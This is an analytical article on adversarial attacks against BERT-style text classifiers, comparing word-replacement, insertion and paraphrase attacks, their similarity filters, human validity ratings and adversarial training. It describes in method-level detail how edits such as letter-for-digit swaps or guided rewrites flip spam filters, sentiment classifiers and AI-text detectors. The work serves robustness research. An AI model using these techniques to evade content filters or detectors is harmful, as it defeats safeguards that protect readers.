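5. Repeat this 50 times. If no version has flipped the label, start a second round with a lower similarity threshold.

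In the first round, the weight in step 3 is

weight = exp(−1000 × max(0, 0.98 − similarity))

A word that lowers the similarity to 0.979 keeps about 37% of its probability. A word that lowers the similarity to 0.95 keeps less than a trillionth of its probability, so the program almost never draws it.

The similarity measure allows the change of word order because it adds up the word vectors of each sentence, leaving out very common words, and compares the two sums. A sum doesn't depend on order, so moving "Turkey" and "EU" doesn't affect the score, though "puts" and "full" do. For the same reason, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get a perfect score. One of the published rewrites turns a victory by the Eagles, an American football team, into a muddled report in which a team "routs the Eagles". The correct label is still "Sport", but the meaning of the sentence has changed.

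RewritingSampler also misses some rewrites. It replaces word pieces (whole words or fragments of rare ones) one for one, so a rewrite always has as many pieces as the original. For example, it could never shorten the headline to "Turkey nears EU membership".

Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni compared RewritingSampler with TextFooler on the same BERT classifiers. They counted a changed label only if the edited text met limits on similarity to the original and on perplexity. The strict setting required a similarity of at least 0.95 and a perplexity no more than twice the original's, while the loose setting required 0.90 and allowed up to five times the original's perplexity. The table shows the percentage of texts still labelled correctly, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

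| Texts | TextFooler, strict | Rewriting, strict | TextFooler, loose | Rewriting, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 84.0 | 76.8 | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Short film reviews | 60.1 | 60.7 | 38.7 | 26.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 49.1 | 23.5 | 20.3 | 16.6 |
| IMDB reviews | 26.7 | 22.2 | 15.0 | 14.2 |

Rewriting did better in seven of the eight comparisons, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the filters. On Yelp, the lead was 25.6 points in the strict setting and 3.7 in the loose one. The comparison also favours RewritingSampler because it optimizes the same kind of similarity measure that the filter uses, while TextFooler optimizes a score from a different model, the Universal Sentence Encoder. TextFooler also returns only one changed text, whereas RewritingSampler could produce up to 100 versions of each news story.

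### The same classifier under different edits

Garg and Ramakrishnan isolated the effect of the kind of edit more cleanly by running BAE with different edits allowed. On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 44.1% when BAE could only replace words, to 32.1% when it could only insert them, and to 20.3% when it could choose either edit for each word.

For 24.3% of the reviews, the attack that could use both replacement and insertion found a flip that replacement alone had missed. For 12.9%, it found one that insertion alone had missed, and 5.7% flipped only when both edits were available.

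Adding insertion to replacement flipped 24.3% of reviews that replacement alone had not, but accuracy fell by only 23.7 points. The difference comes from the roughly 0.6% of reviews on which replacement alone succeeded and the combined attack failed. A greedy search can fail this way when an early insertion leads it away from a replacement that would have worked.

Li, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with CLARE, attacking one BERT classifier on 1,000 AG News stories. They scored similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder.

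| Edits allowed | Attack success rate | Words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge only | 47.2% | 6.2% | 0.79 |
| Replace only | 66.7% | 7.7% | 0.72 |
| Insert only | 68.1% | 7.2% | 0.74 |
| All three | 79.1% | 6.1% | 0.76 |

A tester who used only insertion would have missed flips on at least 11% of the stories, and one who used only replacement would have missed them on at least 12.4%. Combining replacement, insertion and merging also took fewer changes than replacement or insertion alone. Merging did worst, partly because CLARE can merge only noun phrases.

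The similarity scores are less useful for comparing kinds of edit because an insertion keeps every original word in order, which tends to produce a high score even if the inserted word is "not". Garg and Ramakrishnan found that replacing words and then inserting others produced higher similarity scores than replacing alone, although people identified the sentiment of the resulting texts less accurately.

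Success rates from different papers are even harder to compare. Li, Ma and colleagues report that BERT-ATTACK reduced accuracy on AG News from 94.2% to 10.6%, a success rate of about 89%. When Li, Zhang and colleagues ran the same attack on their own classifier, it succeeded on 63.4% of the stories. The average similarity was 0.63 in the first experiment and 0.71 in the second, so stricter filtering probably explains part of the difference. The difference between the two papers' success rates is larger than the gap between CLARE with all three kinds of edit and CLARE with any one kind except merging.

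### Sentence-level attacks that use class probabilities

Older paraphrasing attacks often made little use of the classifier's output. Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*, distinguish attacks that use no feedback, only the label, or the probability of each label. They designed an attack that uses the probabilities.

The attack uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one turns a sentence into a list of numbers and the other turns the numbers back into a sentence. In each round, the attack tries 20 random changes to the numbers, decodes each result and queries the classifier on it. It then shifts the average change towards those that brought the classifier closest to an error, with a penalty for sentences that differ too much from the original. It stops after at most 50 rounds, or 1,000 queries.

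In one experiment, Moraffah and Liu varied the source of the rewrites and the use of feedback separately. The table gives success rates against BERT on news stories, with similarity scores in brackets.

| Feedback | Paraphrases | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% (0.58) | 69.1% (0.66) |
| Labels only | 68.1% (0.59) | 75.4% (0.67) |
| Probabilities used to pick a rewrite | 75.2% (0.56) | 77.3% (0.68) |
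| Probabilities used to guide new rewrites | – | 81.2% (0.72) |

Search matters a great deal for whole-sentence edits too. Using the classifier's probabilities added about 12 points to the attack's success rate for both autoencoder rewrites and paraphrases, while changing the source of the rewrites added between 2 and 7. On IMDB reviews, the autoencoder led by about 2 points with no feedback and by 3 with labels only. When the attack used probabilities only to pick a rewrite, the autoencoder's rate was 52.3%, against 54.7% for paraphrases. Using probabilities to guide new rewrites raised the autoencoder's rate to 62.2%.

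The similarity scores in the last row may not be comparable with the others. Moraffah and Liu say they turned off the similarity penalty for this experiment, but the figures for the full attack are identical to those in their main results, which included the penalty.

An edit counted as a success in these experiments if it produced a wrong label, however little the new text resembled the original. The average similarity scores of 0.56 to 0.72 are below the 0.8 that BAE requires, so many of these edits would not have counted in Garg and Ramakrishnan's tests. Paraphrases made without feedback flipped the labels of 63.4% of the stories, so either BERT is very sensitive to sentence structure or many paraphrases changed more than the structure. Moraffah and Liu note that the paraphrasing method can turn a statement into a question.

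A paraphrase may need to change very little to fool a classifier. An earlier attack by Lei and colleagues could rephrase whole sentences before replacing words. VentureBeat quotes a product review in which the attack changed "The pricing is also cheaper than some of the big name conglomerates out there" to "The price is cheaper than some of the big names below". The classifier's output went from 100% positive to 100% negative.

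### Rewrites by large language models

A large language model can rephrase a text on request, without a synonym table or a list of sentence structures. In principle it can produce almost any wording, but it may keep returning the same few patterns. Suppose a bank asks a model for 100 rewrites of "you should move your savings into bonds", and 40 of them get past the classifier. If 35 of those 40 begin with "It may be worth considering", most of the successful rewrites reveal the same weakness.

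*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) measures this problem in tests of chatbots and similar software. It removes duplicate failures, clusters the rest by similarity and counts how many clusters each test reaches. A test that reaches three of ten clusters has 30% coverage. Tests should be compared on samples with the same number of failures, because a test with more failures tends to reach more clusters by chance. Testers of text classifiers could use this measure instead of the success rate, which can't distinguish 40 versions of one weakness from 40 different weaknesses.

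The closest evidence for classifiers comes from detectors of AI-written text. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) pairs each of 16,000 human-written texts with one of 36 attack methods and one of six language models. Depending on the method, 42.3% to 78.2% of the rewrites in a sample of 2,000 fooled at least one detector.

The study also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare which words the methods edited. This measure is 0 when two sets of edits have the same distribution, and it averaged 0.38 between methods and 0.07 within a single method. Repeating one method is therefore likely to produce many similar edits, while adding a second method widens the range considerably.

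However, the 36 methods include character tricks such as invisible or unusual symbols, which differ a lot from paraphrases. The average of 0.38 may therefore overstate how much two rewriting prompts differ. Different edits may also expose the same weakness, and the divergence can't show whether they do.

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and three language models rephrase statements to change the output of a classifier that separates truths from lies. The models get up to ten attempts per statement, and each prompt includes the earlier attempts and the classifier's response. This feedback could make the attempts more varied or less. Because the attempts aren't independent, ten failures in a row are weaker evidence of robustness than ten failures from independent rewrites would be. The models also do plain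 rewrites, with one call per statement. These are a useful comparison because some labels will flip even when the model isn't trying to fool the classifier.

Free rewrites are also hard to filter automatically. *SPARTA* (2025), a study of adversarial paraphrases for image-analysis models, notes that the right similarity cutoff depends on the model that computes the score. Many testers now have a language model rate the paraphrases instead, but *SPARTA* describes the reliability of these ratings as an open question.

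### Wider candidate sets and changed labels

Defenders of synonym attacks can object that these wider candidate sets also let in more edits that change the correct label, and the published examples support this objection. RewritingSampler changed a business story about job cuts at the "toothpaste maker" Colgate-Palmolive into one about a "software maker", and the classifier labelled it as technology news. It also turned a reviewer's complaint that a film would not convince intelligent viewers into praise for a "rather intelligent movie". The classifier switched to "positive", which is arguably the correct label for the rewritten review.

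The design of RewritingSampler makes such errors more likely. For each label, Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni trained a separate language model on texts with all the other labels, so the model that rewrites business stories learned its vocabulary from technology, sports and world news. Its word choices are more likely to flip the classifier's prediction, but they also push the story towards a different topic.

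Inserting one word can have a similar effect. In one of CLARE's examples, a classifier classifies whether a sentence follows from a short passage about a failed spell. When CLARE changed "nothing happened" to "nothing unexpected happened", the classifier labeled the passage as contradicting a sentence about the spell not working, and many readers might agree with that label.

Removing CLARE's constraints also raises its success rate. Without the similarity filter, the rate rose from 79.1% to 82.4%. Without the requirement that a word be likely under the language model, it reached 95.7%, but average similarity fell from 0.76 to 0.61 and perplexity nearly doubled.

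Adding candidate edits to a set keeps every valid example the smaller set contained, but it can reduce the number of valid examples an attack reports, because most attacks stop at the first flip they accept. For example, an attack on "the food was good" might try "bad", which flips the classifier's label but also reverses the meaning, and stop before testing "tasty". A tester can avoid this by collecting several flips per text and checking whether each is valid before choosing one.

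Restricting an attack to synonyms doesn't solve the problem either, since TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling", and it would exclude the headline about Turkey.

### Training on one kind of edit

Developers often test whether adversarial training has made a classifier more robust by attacking the retrained classifier. Most published experiments use the same attack for training and testing. The table gives attack success rates against BERT before and after retraining. The second row comes from *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), which uses beam search, and the rates for BERT-ATTACK are calculated from the accuracies that Li, Ma and colleagues report.

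| Attack used for training and testing | Texts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | News stories | 79.1% | 61.1% |
| Context-aware beam search | News stories | 85.7% | 66.1% |
| BERT-ATTACK | Sentence pairs | 90.7% | 72.7% |

All three rates fell by 18 to 20 points, but each attack still succeeded on more than 60% of the texts. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) also reports a large improvement after retraining, again measured with the same attack. None of these results show whether the classifier became more robust to other edits.

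Li, Zhang and colleagues report in a footnote that, in preliminary experiments, other attacks had more difficulty than CLARE in fooling the classifier trained on CLARE's examples. But they already had more difficulty before the training, when TextFooler succeeded on 56.1% of the news stories and CLARE on 79.1%. The footnote doesn't give the drop in the other attacks' success rates, so it isn't evidence that the protection carried over to them.

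SP-Defense, the training method by Xu and colleagues, more than halved the success rate of their one-word attack on AG News but lowered TextFooler's by only about four percentage points. Both attacks replace words, so the protection carried over poorly even between two similar kinds of edit.

There is better evidence that protection carries over between classifiers. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) describes Atinter, a separate model that tries to undo adversarial edits before the classifier reads the text. Its developers trained it on attacks against BERT and used it with RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ALBERT. It raised their accuracy under TextFooler attacks by an average of 16.6%. The developers suggest this worked partly because attacks on the same dataset tend to make similar changes. If so, Atinter may have learned to recognise typical word swaps, which would help little against a rewritten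 sentence.

Some defences, by design, can work against only one kind of edit. Li, Zhang and colleagues note that a spell checker often undoes character attacks. It would leave "EU puts Turkey on track for full membership" unchanged, however, because every word is spelled correctly.

To measure how well training on one kind of edit protects against others, researchers would have to train a separate classifier on each kind and attack every classifier with every kind. The three success rates in the table cover only the cases where the training and test edits match, which are probably the most favourable to the classifier.

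### Short fixed lists of edits

Some tests apply the same few edits to every text instead of searching for edits that fool the classifier. *Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) tested a DistilBERT spam filter this way. The filter was 98.75% accurate on ordinary text messages and caught 66 of the 71 spam messages in the test set.

The experimenters took a few spam messages and replaced some letters with digits, as in "netw0rk cust0mer", then added extra spaces and finally the phrase "Thanks for your time." They recorded the filter's spam probability after each step. In the examples they show, no message went from spam to legitimate, and most probabilities hardly changed.

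The letter substitutions had the opposite effect on one message that the filter had originally missed, raising its spam probability from near 0 to nearly 1. When the experimenters added a cleaning step that normalised the text, the filter missed the message again. A cleaning step meant to protect a filter can therefore also remove evidence that the filter uses to detect spam.

Passing this test shows that these particular edits didn't change how the filter classified these particular messages. The experimenters chose the edits in advance, without using the filter's output to decide which letters to change, whereas an attack like DeepWordBug first looks for the words that most affect the classification. Hummel and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that the filter is robust in general.

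Even for the edits on the list, a small sample can't rule out a fairly high failure rate. Suppose a test of all 66 detected spam messages had found no flips. If those messages were a random sample of the spam that the filter detects, the 95% upper bound on the flip rate would still be about 3/66, or 4.5%. The test gives no bound for edits that aren't on the list, such as rephrasing the offer.

A fixed list is more useful for comparing versions of the same classifier. The developer tests every version on the same edits, so if an update starts to miss "netw0rk cust0mer", the developer knows the change came from the classifier and not from a search that happened to find better edits. The comparison stops working if the developer trains the classifier on the listed edits, because the new version can then pass by learning only those edits.

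## Human judgements of which examples are valid

An attack's filters can miss a false alarm. *AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a question about leaving an iPhone plugged in "after 100% charged". The BAE attack replaced "charged" with "indicted", which is a synonym only in the legal sense, and its filters accepted the edit.

A filter can also reject an edit that keeps the meaning. One review in the experiments by Morris and colleagues concludes that a film "could be a passable date film". TextFooler flipped the label from negative to positive by changing "passable" to "presentable". With stricter filters, the attack could not flip the label for this review, although the two words mean nearly the same thing there.

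Changing "at home" to "at cinema" in "I watched the movie at home, it was nice" changes the meaning, but the review is still positive. Most filters and most surveys of human readers check whether an edit preserves the meaning rather than the correct label, so an edit that fails them may still be a valid adversarial example.

### How filters score an edit

TextFooler filters words by their similarity scores in a word embedding. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested how well these scores separate true synonyms from other words. They counted a word as a synonym only if it matched the original word's sense in the sentence. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" matches, but "urge" belongs to another sense of "recommend".

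The embedding scored 0.980 at separating true synonyms from antonyms, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing, but only 0.627 at separating them from synonyms of the wrong sense. It scored 0.433 for other forms of the same word, such as "recommends", which means these forms tend to be more similar to the original word in the embedding than true synonyms are. Raising the similarity threshold therefore tends to remove true synonyms while keeping ungrammatical changes of tense or number.

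Sentence encoders have a different weakness, in that changing a single word can have little effect on their similarity scores. They turn each text into a vector (a list of numbers) and compare the vectors. For example, an encoder might add up one vector per word, where all the word vectors have the same length and different words have a similarity of 0. If an attack replaces one word in a sentence of 20 different words with an unrelated word, 19 of the 20 word vectors stay the same, and the similarity is 19/20 = 0.95.

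Opposites score even higher, because they appear in similar contexts and often have similar lists. Huang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.846 between BERT's lists for "accept" and "reject". In the made-up encoder, swapping one for the other gives a score of (19 + 0.846)/20, or about 0.99, even though it reverses the sentence's meaning.

Real encoders do more than add, but Chiang and Lee found a similar pattern in the Universal Sentence Encoder. They took news stories that TextFooler had attacked and replaced up to ten of the attacked words with one kind of substitute at a time. Texts with antonyms scored about as high as texts with synonyms. Even random common words left the similarity at roughly 0.80 or above, while attacks often set their thresholds at about 0.85 or lower. This is probably because most encoders are not trained on pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words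 but differ in meaning.

A filter can reduce the problem by scoring only the words around the edit. AEON, a program by Huang and colleagues, scores a window of five words around each change and combines that score with the whole text's. With the made-up encoder, an unrelated word would lower the similarity of a five-word window to 4/5, or 0.80, instead of 0.95.

Perplexity filters measure fluency. A language model estimates the probability p of each word in its context, and the perplexity of a text of N words is

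perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

If four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, the perplexity is about 4. Replacing the last word with one that has a probability of 0.0001 raises it to about 32, if the other probabilities stay the same. A perplexity filter catches odd words like this but not fluent edits that reverse the meaning. In one AEON example, an attack changed "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking" to "a terrible, naturally dramatic piece". AEON gave the edit a fluency score of 0.22, just above the threshold of 0.21. The meaning score was 0.58, well below the required 0.87, so only the meaning filter would have removed the edit.

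Grammar checkers such as LanguageTool apply thousands of hand-written rules. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of only 0.97 errors per text.

### TextFooler with stricter filters

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as an attack that preserves meaning, grammar and the labels that people assign. Morris and colleagues checked the claim about meaning by showing people the original and changed texts side by side, with the differences highlighted. The raters scored from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. For each combination of attack and dataset, the study collected ten ratings on each of 100 examples.

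Morris and colleagues required an average rating of at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and those from Alzantot's genetic attack averaged 2.70.

Raters' judgements depend heavily on how the question is worded. If a survey asks how similar two sentences are, people tend to give high ratings to any pair that shares most of its words. In a first trial for *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021), many raters agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. The researchers then added a note explaining that the question was about meaning, not whether both words fit.

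Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose new similarity thresholds. They asked people about pairs of words, grouped the pairs by similarity and set the word threshold at 0.9. Keeping that word threshold, they generated examples at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.98, where raters on average agreed that the examples kept the original meaning. They give TextFooler's word threshold as 0.5, which is looser than the 0.7 that Jin and colleagues report. The sentence thresholds of TextFooler and the stricter attack by Morris and colleagues aren't directly comparable, because the stricter attack used a different encoder, based on BERT.

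They also added LanguageTool as a filter and kept TextFooler's search algorithm. The table shows the results against BERT. The researchers collected no ratings for SNLI or MNLI, a similar dataset of sentence pairs.

| Texts | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, stricter filters | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, stricter filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
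| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The stricter attack's examples were also harder to spot. People shown a mixture of original and changed film reviews identified which were computer-altered with 69.2% accuracy for TextFooler and 58.8% for the stricter version, compared with 50% for guessing. In one of the stricter attack's successful examples, "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" is changed to "Skip the films", and the classifier labels this advice to avoid the film as positive.

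Morris and colleagues removed the filters one at a time to see which had the most effect. On short film reviews, the attack's success rate rose from 10.6% to 11.6% without the grammar checker, to 28.7% without the sentence filter and to 52.9% without the word filter. On Yelp, it rose from 5.3% to 74.6% without the word filter. The word filter therefore blocked flips on a large share of the texts, but nobody rated those flips, so the experiment doesn't show how many were valid.

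The same study traced TextFooler's lead over the genetic attack to its looser filters. When both attacks used TextFooler's filters, TextFooler's search succeeded on 91.1% of film reviews and the genetic search on 95.0%. With the stricter filters, the rates were 10.6% and 12.0%. The genetic search succeeded slightly more often in both cases, though it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

### Are classifiers more robust than the attacks suggest?

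The fall from 86.6% to 10.6% could mean that BERT withstands most valid edits and that most of the attacks' counted successes used invalid ones. It could also mean that the strict filters removed many valid examples along with the invalid ones.

Hauser and colleagues argue that BERT is robust. They showed people single replacements made by four attacks on BERT, each within a short stretch of the text, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the meaning survived. A replacement passed if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree"). The share of ratings above 5 was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS (an attack that uses WordNet synonyms without further filters), 7% for BERT-ATTACK and 3% for BAE.

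Most changed texts contain several replacements. Hauser and colleagues count a text as valid only if every replacement in it is valid, and they estimate the share of valid texts as

share valid = Σ p(i) × vⁱ

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that changed i words and v is the share of single replacements that pass. With v = 24%, a text with one replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has a 5.8% chance and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. Averaged over all texts, the estimate is about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, which is the basis for the claim that 96% to 99% of the examples don't preserve meaning.

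The multiplication assumes that the replacements in a text are independent. If valid replacements cluster in certain texts, the true share is higher than the estimate. In the extreme case, where each text's replacements are either all valid or all invalid, it could be 24% for TextFooler, which would still mean that most of its successes fail this standard. Hauser and colleagues, however, expect the true share to be lower than their estimate, because several small changes together may alter the meaning even if a reader would accept each one alone.

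Chiang and Lee reached a similar conclusion by examining the replacement words. Of 26,600 replacements that PWWS made in news stories, only about 20% were synonyms in the right sense, while 75% were synonyms in a different sense. TextFooler's source of synonyms did worse. On average, only 0.22 of its 30 candidates for an attacked word were WordNet synonyms in the right sense, and 27.22 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the word.

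These counts probably understate the number of usable replacements. A program chose the sense of each word and may have chosen wrongly. WordNet also lacks many words that would work in a particular sentence, and Chiang and Lee didn't have people rate the 27 unclassified candidates. Even a synonym in the wrong sense can leave the label unchanged. For example, "I highly urge it" is poor English, but it would still be a favourable review.

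Hauser and colleagues found another reason for TextFooler's high success rate. TextFooler checks sentence similarity by comparing each new text with the previous version rather than the original, so small edits can add up to a large change. If two successive edits each just meet the limit of 0.878, the similarity between the original and the final text can be as low as 2 × 0.878² − 1, or about 0.54.

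The table shows the success rate against BERT when Hauser and colleagues always compared the new text with the original, and then tightened the thresholds.

| Filters | News stories | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler as published | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Same thresholds, compared with the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| Word 0.7, sentence 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| Word 0.8, sentence 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

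Most of the fall on news stories came from preventing drift, without changing the thresholds. The attack still flipped nearly half of the Yelp reviews, which is hard to reconcile with the title's claim that BERT is robust. Hauser and colleagues didn't have people rate the outputs of these adjusted attacks, so the remaining flips may be valid examples or more invalid ones.

Low validity among an attack's outputs also doesn't prove that the texts are safe, because the attack may stop at an invalid flip before trying a valid one. The estimate of 96% to 99% applies only to the examples that the attacks returned, so it doesn't measure how many texts have no valid adversarial example.

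### Changed meaning and changed labels

A larger survey, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked about labels as well as meaning. Its 378 participants read film and service reviews of up to 50 words, some original and some changed by one of nine attacks. They chose the same label as the dataset for 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the changed texts.

People disagreed with the dataset's labels on 28.1% of the altered reviews, but not all of these cases are false alarms, because people also disagreed with the labels on 11.2% of the unaltered reviews. The difference of about 17 percentage points is a better rough estimate of how often the edits changed what readers thought the label was.

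The attacks differed widely. The table includes six of them, and its last column gives participants' ratings of whether the edit preserved the meaning, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

| Texts | Readers gave the original label | Readers thought a computer had altered it | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
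| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| Faster version of Alzantot's attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Original reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

Guessing between two labels would give 50%, so BAE and CLARE often removed or reversed the sentiment. Their outputs still aroused less suspicion than those of most other attacks, so an edit can sound natural and not be a valid adversarial example.

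TextFooler shows the opposite pattern. Its meaning rating lies between "somehow" and "almost", yet readers gave its altered reviews the original label nearly as often as they did unaltered reviews. The gap was not statistically significant, though with roughly 210 labels per attack, the survey could have missed a small difference. Many of TextFooler's edits thus seem to damage a review's wording and meaning without changing whether it is positive or negative.

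This helps reconcile the survey with the much harsher estimate by Hauser and colleagues. Both studies rank TextFooler first, then PWWS, BERT-ATTACK and BAE, but the survey measured whether the label survives, while Hauser and colleagues judged whether every replacement keeps the meaning. The survey also found that changing more of the words made texts less clear and more suspicious, but found no link between the share of changed words and whether readers gave the original label. A developer checking whether a sentiment classifier makes mistakes could reasonably count most of TextFooler's flips, but someone checking whether a spammer could use the changed texts on real readers should count far fewer.

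The evidence on labels is mixed, however. Two people rated a sample for Xu and colleagues and judged that TextFooler preserved the label of only 69% of film reviews.

The survey's results on grammar are harder to interpret. People said that 40.6% of the changed texts contained new grammar errors, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%. Oddly, the study also reports that readers were less suspicious of texts with errors and saw fewer errors in texts with more changed words. The questionnaire asked whether a text respects grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. The analysis may have counted "yes" as an error, which would explain both odd results.

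### How many false alarms remain after filtering

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built a benchmark for language models by running 14 attack methods on five language tasks and having people check the resulting examples. Passing required at least four of five annotators to agree on the original label, and only about 10% of the examples passed. The researchers describe the rest as invalid or ambiguous.

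The four-in-five rule is strict, but it doesn't explain most of the rejections. If each annotator independently gave the original label 88.8% of the time, as readers of unaltered reviews did in the survey, about 90% of texts would pass. At 71.9%, the survey's average for changed texts, about 57% would pass. These are rough estimates, because real annotators don't make mistakes independently and some of the benchmark's tasks are harder than sentiment.

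The selection before the human check may also have increased the number of false alarms. Wang and colleagues kept only examples that fooled three different models. An edit that changes the correct label will often pass this step, because all three models will give the new label. A valid example is less likely to pass, since it has to exploit a weakness that all three models share.

Models still failed on many of the examples that survived the human check. ELECTRA, one of the strongest models tested, scored 93.16 on the ordinary tasks and 41.69 on the adversarial version. So there are many valid adversarial examples, and false alarms can't account for every failure. But the 51-point drop doesn't measure how common such failures are, because the researchers selected the examples for their ability to fool similar models.

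To measure false alarms directly, Huang and colleagues generated 8,000 test cases with four methods for five datasets, and 3,262 of the cases changed a classifier's output. Three people rated each case in a sample of 500 of these. The edit changed the correct label in 44% of the sample, changed the meaning in 71% and made the text unnatural in 57%. Only 15% kept the original meaning and still read naturally.

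At least 27% of the flips must therefore have changed the meaning but not the label. Developers who require identical meaning would discard these cases, although each one shows the classifier mislabelling a text whose correct label is known. If the false alarm rate of 44% holds for all 3,262 flips, about 1,435 are false alarms and 1,827 are real errors. The study reports 1,435 real errors, which appears to be a mistake.

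Huang and colleagues filtered the flips with AEON, which was designed to catch changes that ordinary similarity scores overlook. Of the remaining flips, 26.2% were still false alarms, down from 44.0% before filtering.

False alarms also affect training. Huang and colleagues added flips to a sentiment classifier's training data, choosing either random ones or those with the highest AEON scores. The high-scoring flips improved accuracy and lowered the success rate of PWWS attacks, but accuracy soon fell as they added more random flips.

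### Valid examples that filters reject

None of these studies counted how many valid candidates a filter rejects. Morris and colleagues rated examples that passed each threshold, and Huang and colleagues rated flips that had passed the attacks' own filters. To count the valid rejects, researchers would have to save the rejected candidates and have people judge a random sample of them.

Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted some replacements with similarity scores below the thresholds that Morris and colleagues had chosen, but didn't report how many. This is partly because Morris and colleagues set their thresholds using average ratings. For example, if people rate half the pairs with a word similarity of 0.8 as 5 and the other half as 2, the average is 3.5. A threshold that requires an average of 4 then excludes all of these pairs, including the half that people rated as perfect.

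Morris and colleagues also print ten randomly chosen attacks on film reviews. The stricter filters blocked the attack on eight reviews whose classification TextFooler had flipped. Some of TextFooler's changes to these reviews were clearly bad, such as changing "a story powerful enough" to "a story pompous enough", or "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". But changing "passable" to "presentable" looks valid, and so does changing "riveting" to "scintillating" in another review, though the attack made a grammatical error elsewhere in that sentence. Ten examples are far too few to estimate how often the stricter filters block valid changes.

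The success rate of 10.6% is best read as a rough lower bound on the share of reviews with a valid flip. It could be too high, since an average rating of 4.18 is consistent with some accepted flips being invalid, or much too low if the word filter rejected many edits like "presentable". Because there are no ratings for the rejected candidates, the true figure could lie almost anywhere between the strict and loose results.

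### Language models as judges of meaning

Veeramachaneni describes using a large language model to compare sentences but does not report how often it agreed with people, and *SPARTA* leaves open whether such ratings are reliable. It is therefore unclear whether a language model would have accepted fewer invalid examples than the older filters, or rejected fewer valid ones.

A high rate of agreement wouldn't settle this by itself. In the sample by Huang and colleagues, 71% of the edits changed the meaning. A judge that answered "changed" every time would agree with people on 71% of the cases and reject every valid example. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

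κ_agreement = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the judge that always answers "changed", the observed and expected agreement are both 71%, so the statistic is 0. A developer would also need to know how often the judge accepts an edit that people reject, and how often it rejects one that they accept.

Disagreement between people limits how well any judge can do. When Morris and colleagues collected ratings of meaning, an average of only 5.09 out of ten raters chose the most popular of the five answers. When Huang and colleagues asked people for labels, agreement was substantial, with an average kappa of 0.76. These figures are on different scales, but they suggest that testers may get more consistent answers by asking a judge for a text's label than by asking whether two texts mean the same.

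Another risk is that a language model used to judge a classifier built on a similar model may make the same error on unusual wording. Its label would then match the classifier's wrong one, and a real adversarial example would be counted as a false alarm.

### When the label should change but doesn't

All these tests assume that the edit doesn't change the correct label, so if the classifier's output stays the same, the attack records no error. But the edit may have changed the correct label without changing the classifier's output.

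Suppose a bank's chatbot writes "We don't recommend moving your savings into bonds", and the bank's rules don't treat this as financial advice. Deleting "don't" turns it into advice. A classifier that still outputs "not financial advice" has made exactly the kind of error that the bank wants to prevent. For a classifier with two labels that gets the original text right, there are four possible outcomes:

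| Correct label after the edit | Classifier's label | What happened | What the usual test records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Correct answer | No error |
| Same | Changed | Adversarial example | Error |
| Changed | Changed | Correct answer | Error (a false alarm) |
| Changed | Same | Wrong answer | No error |

In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, people rated only cases where the edits had changed the classifier's output. The output stayed the same in 4,738 of the 8,000 test cases. If the edits had changed the correct label in even 5% of those 4,738, the classifiers would have made about 237 more uncounted errors.

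Better filters can't reveal these errors, because a perfect filter removes every edit that changes the label. SP-Defense risks training the classifier on false alarms, which can make these errors more common by teaching it to ignore words that should decide the label.

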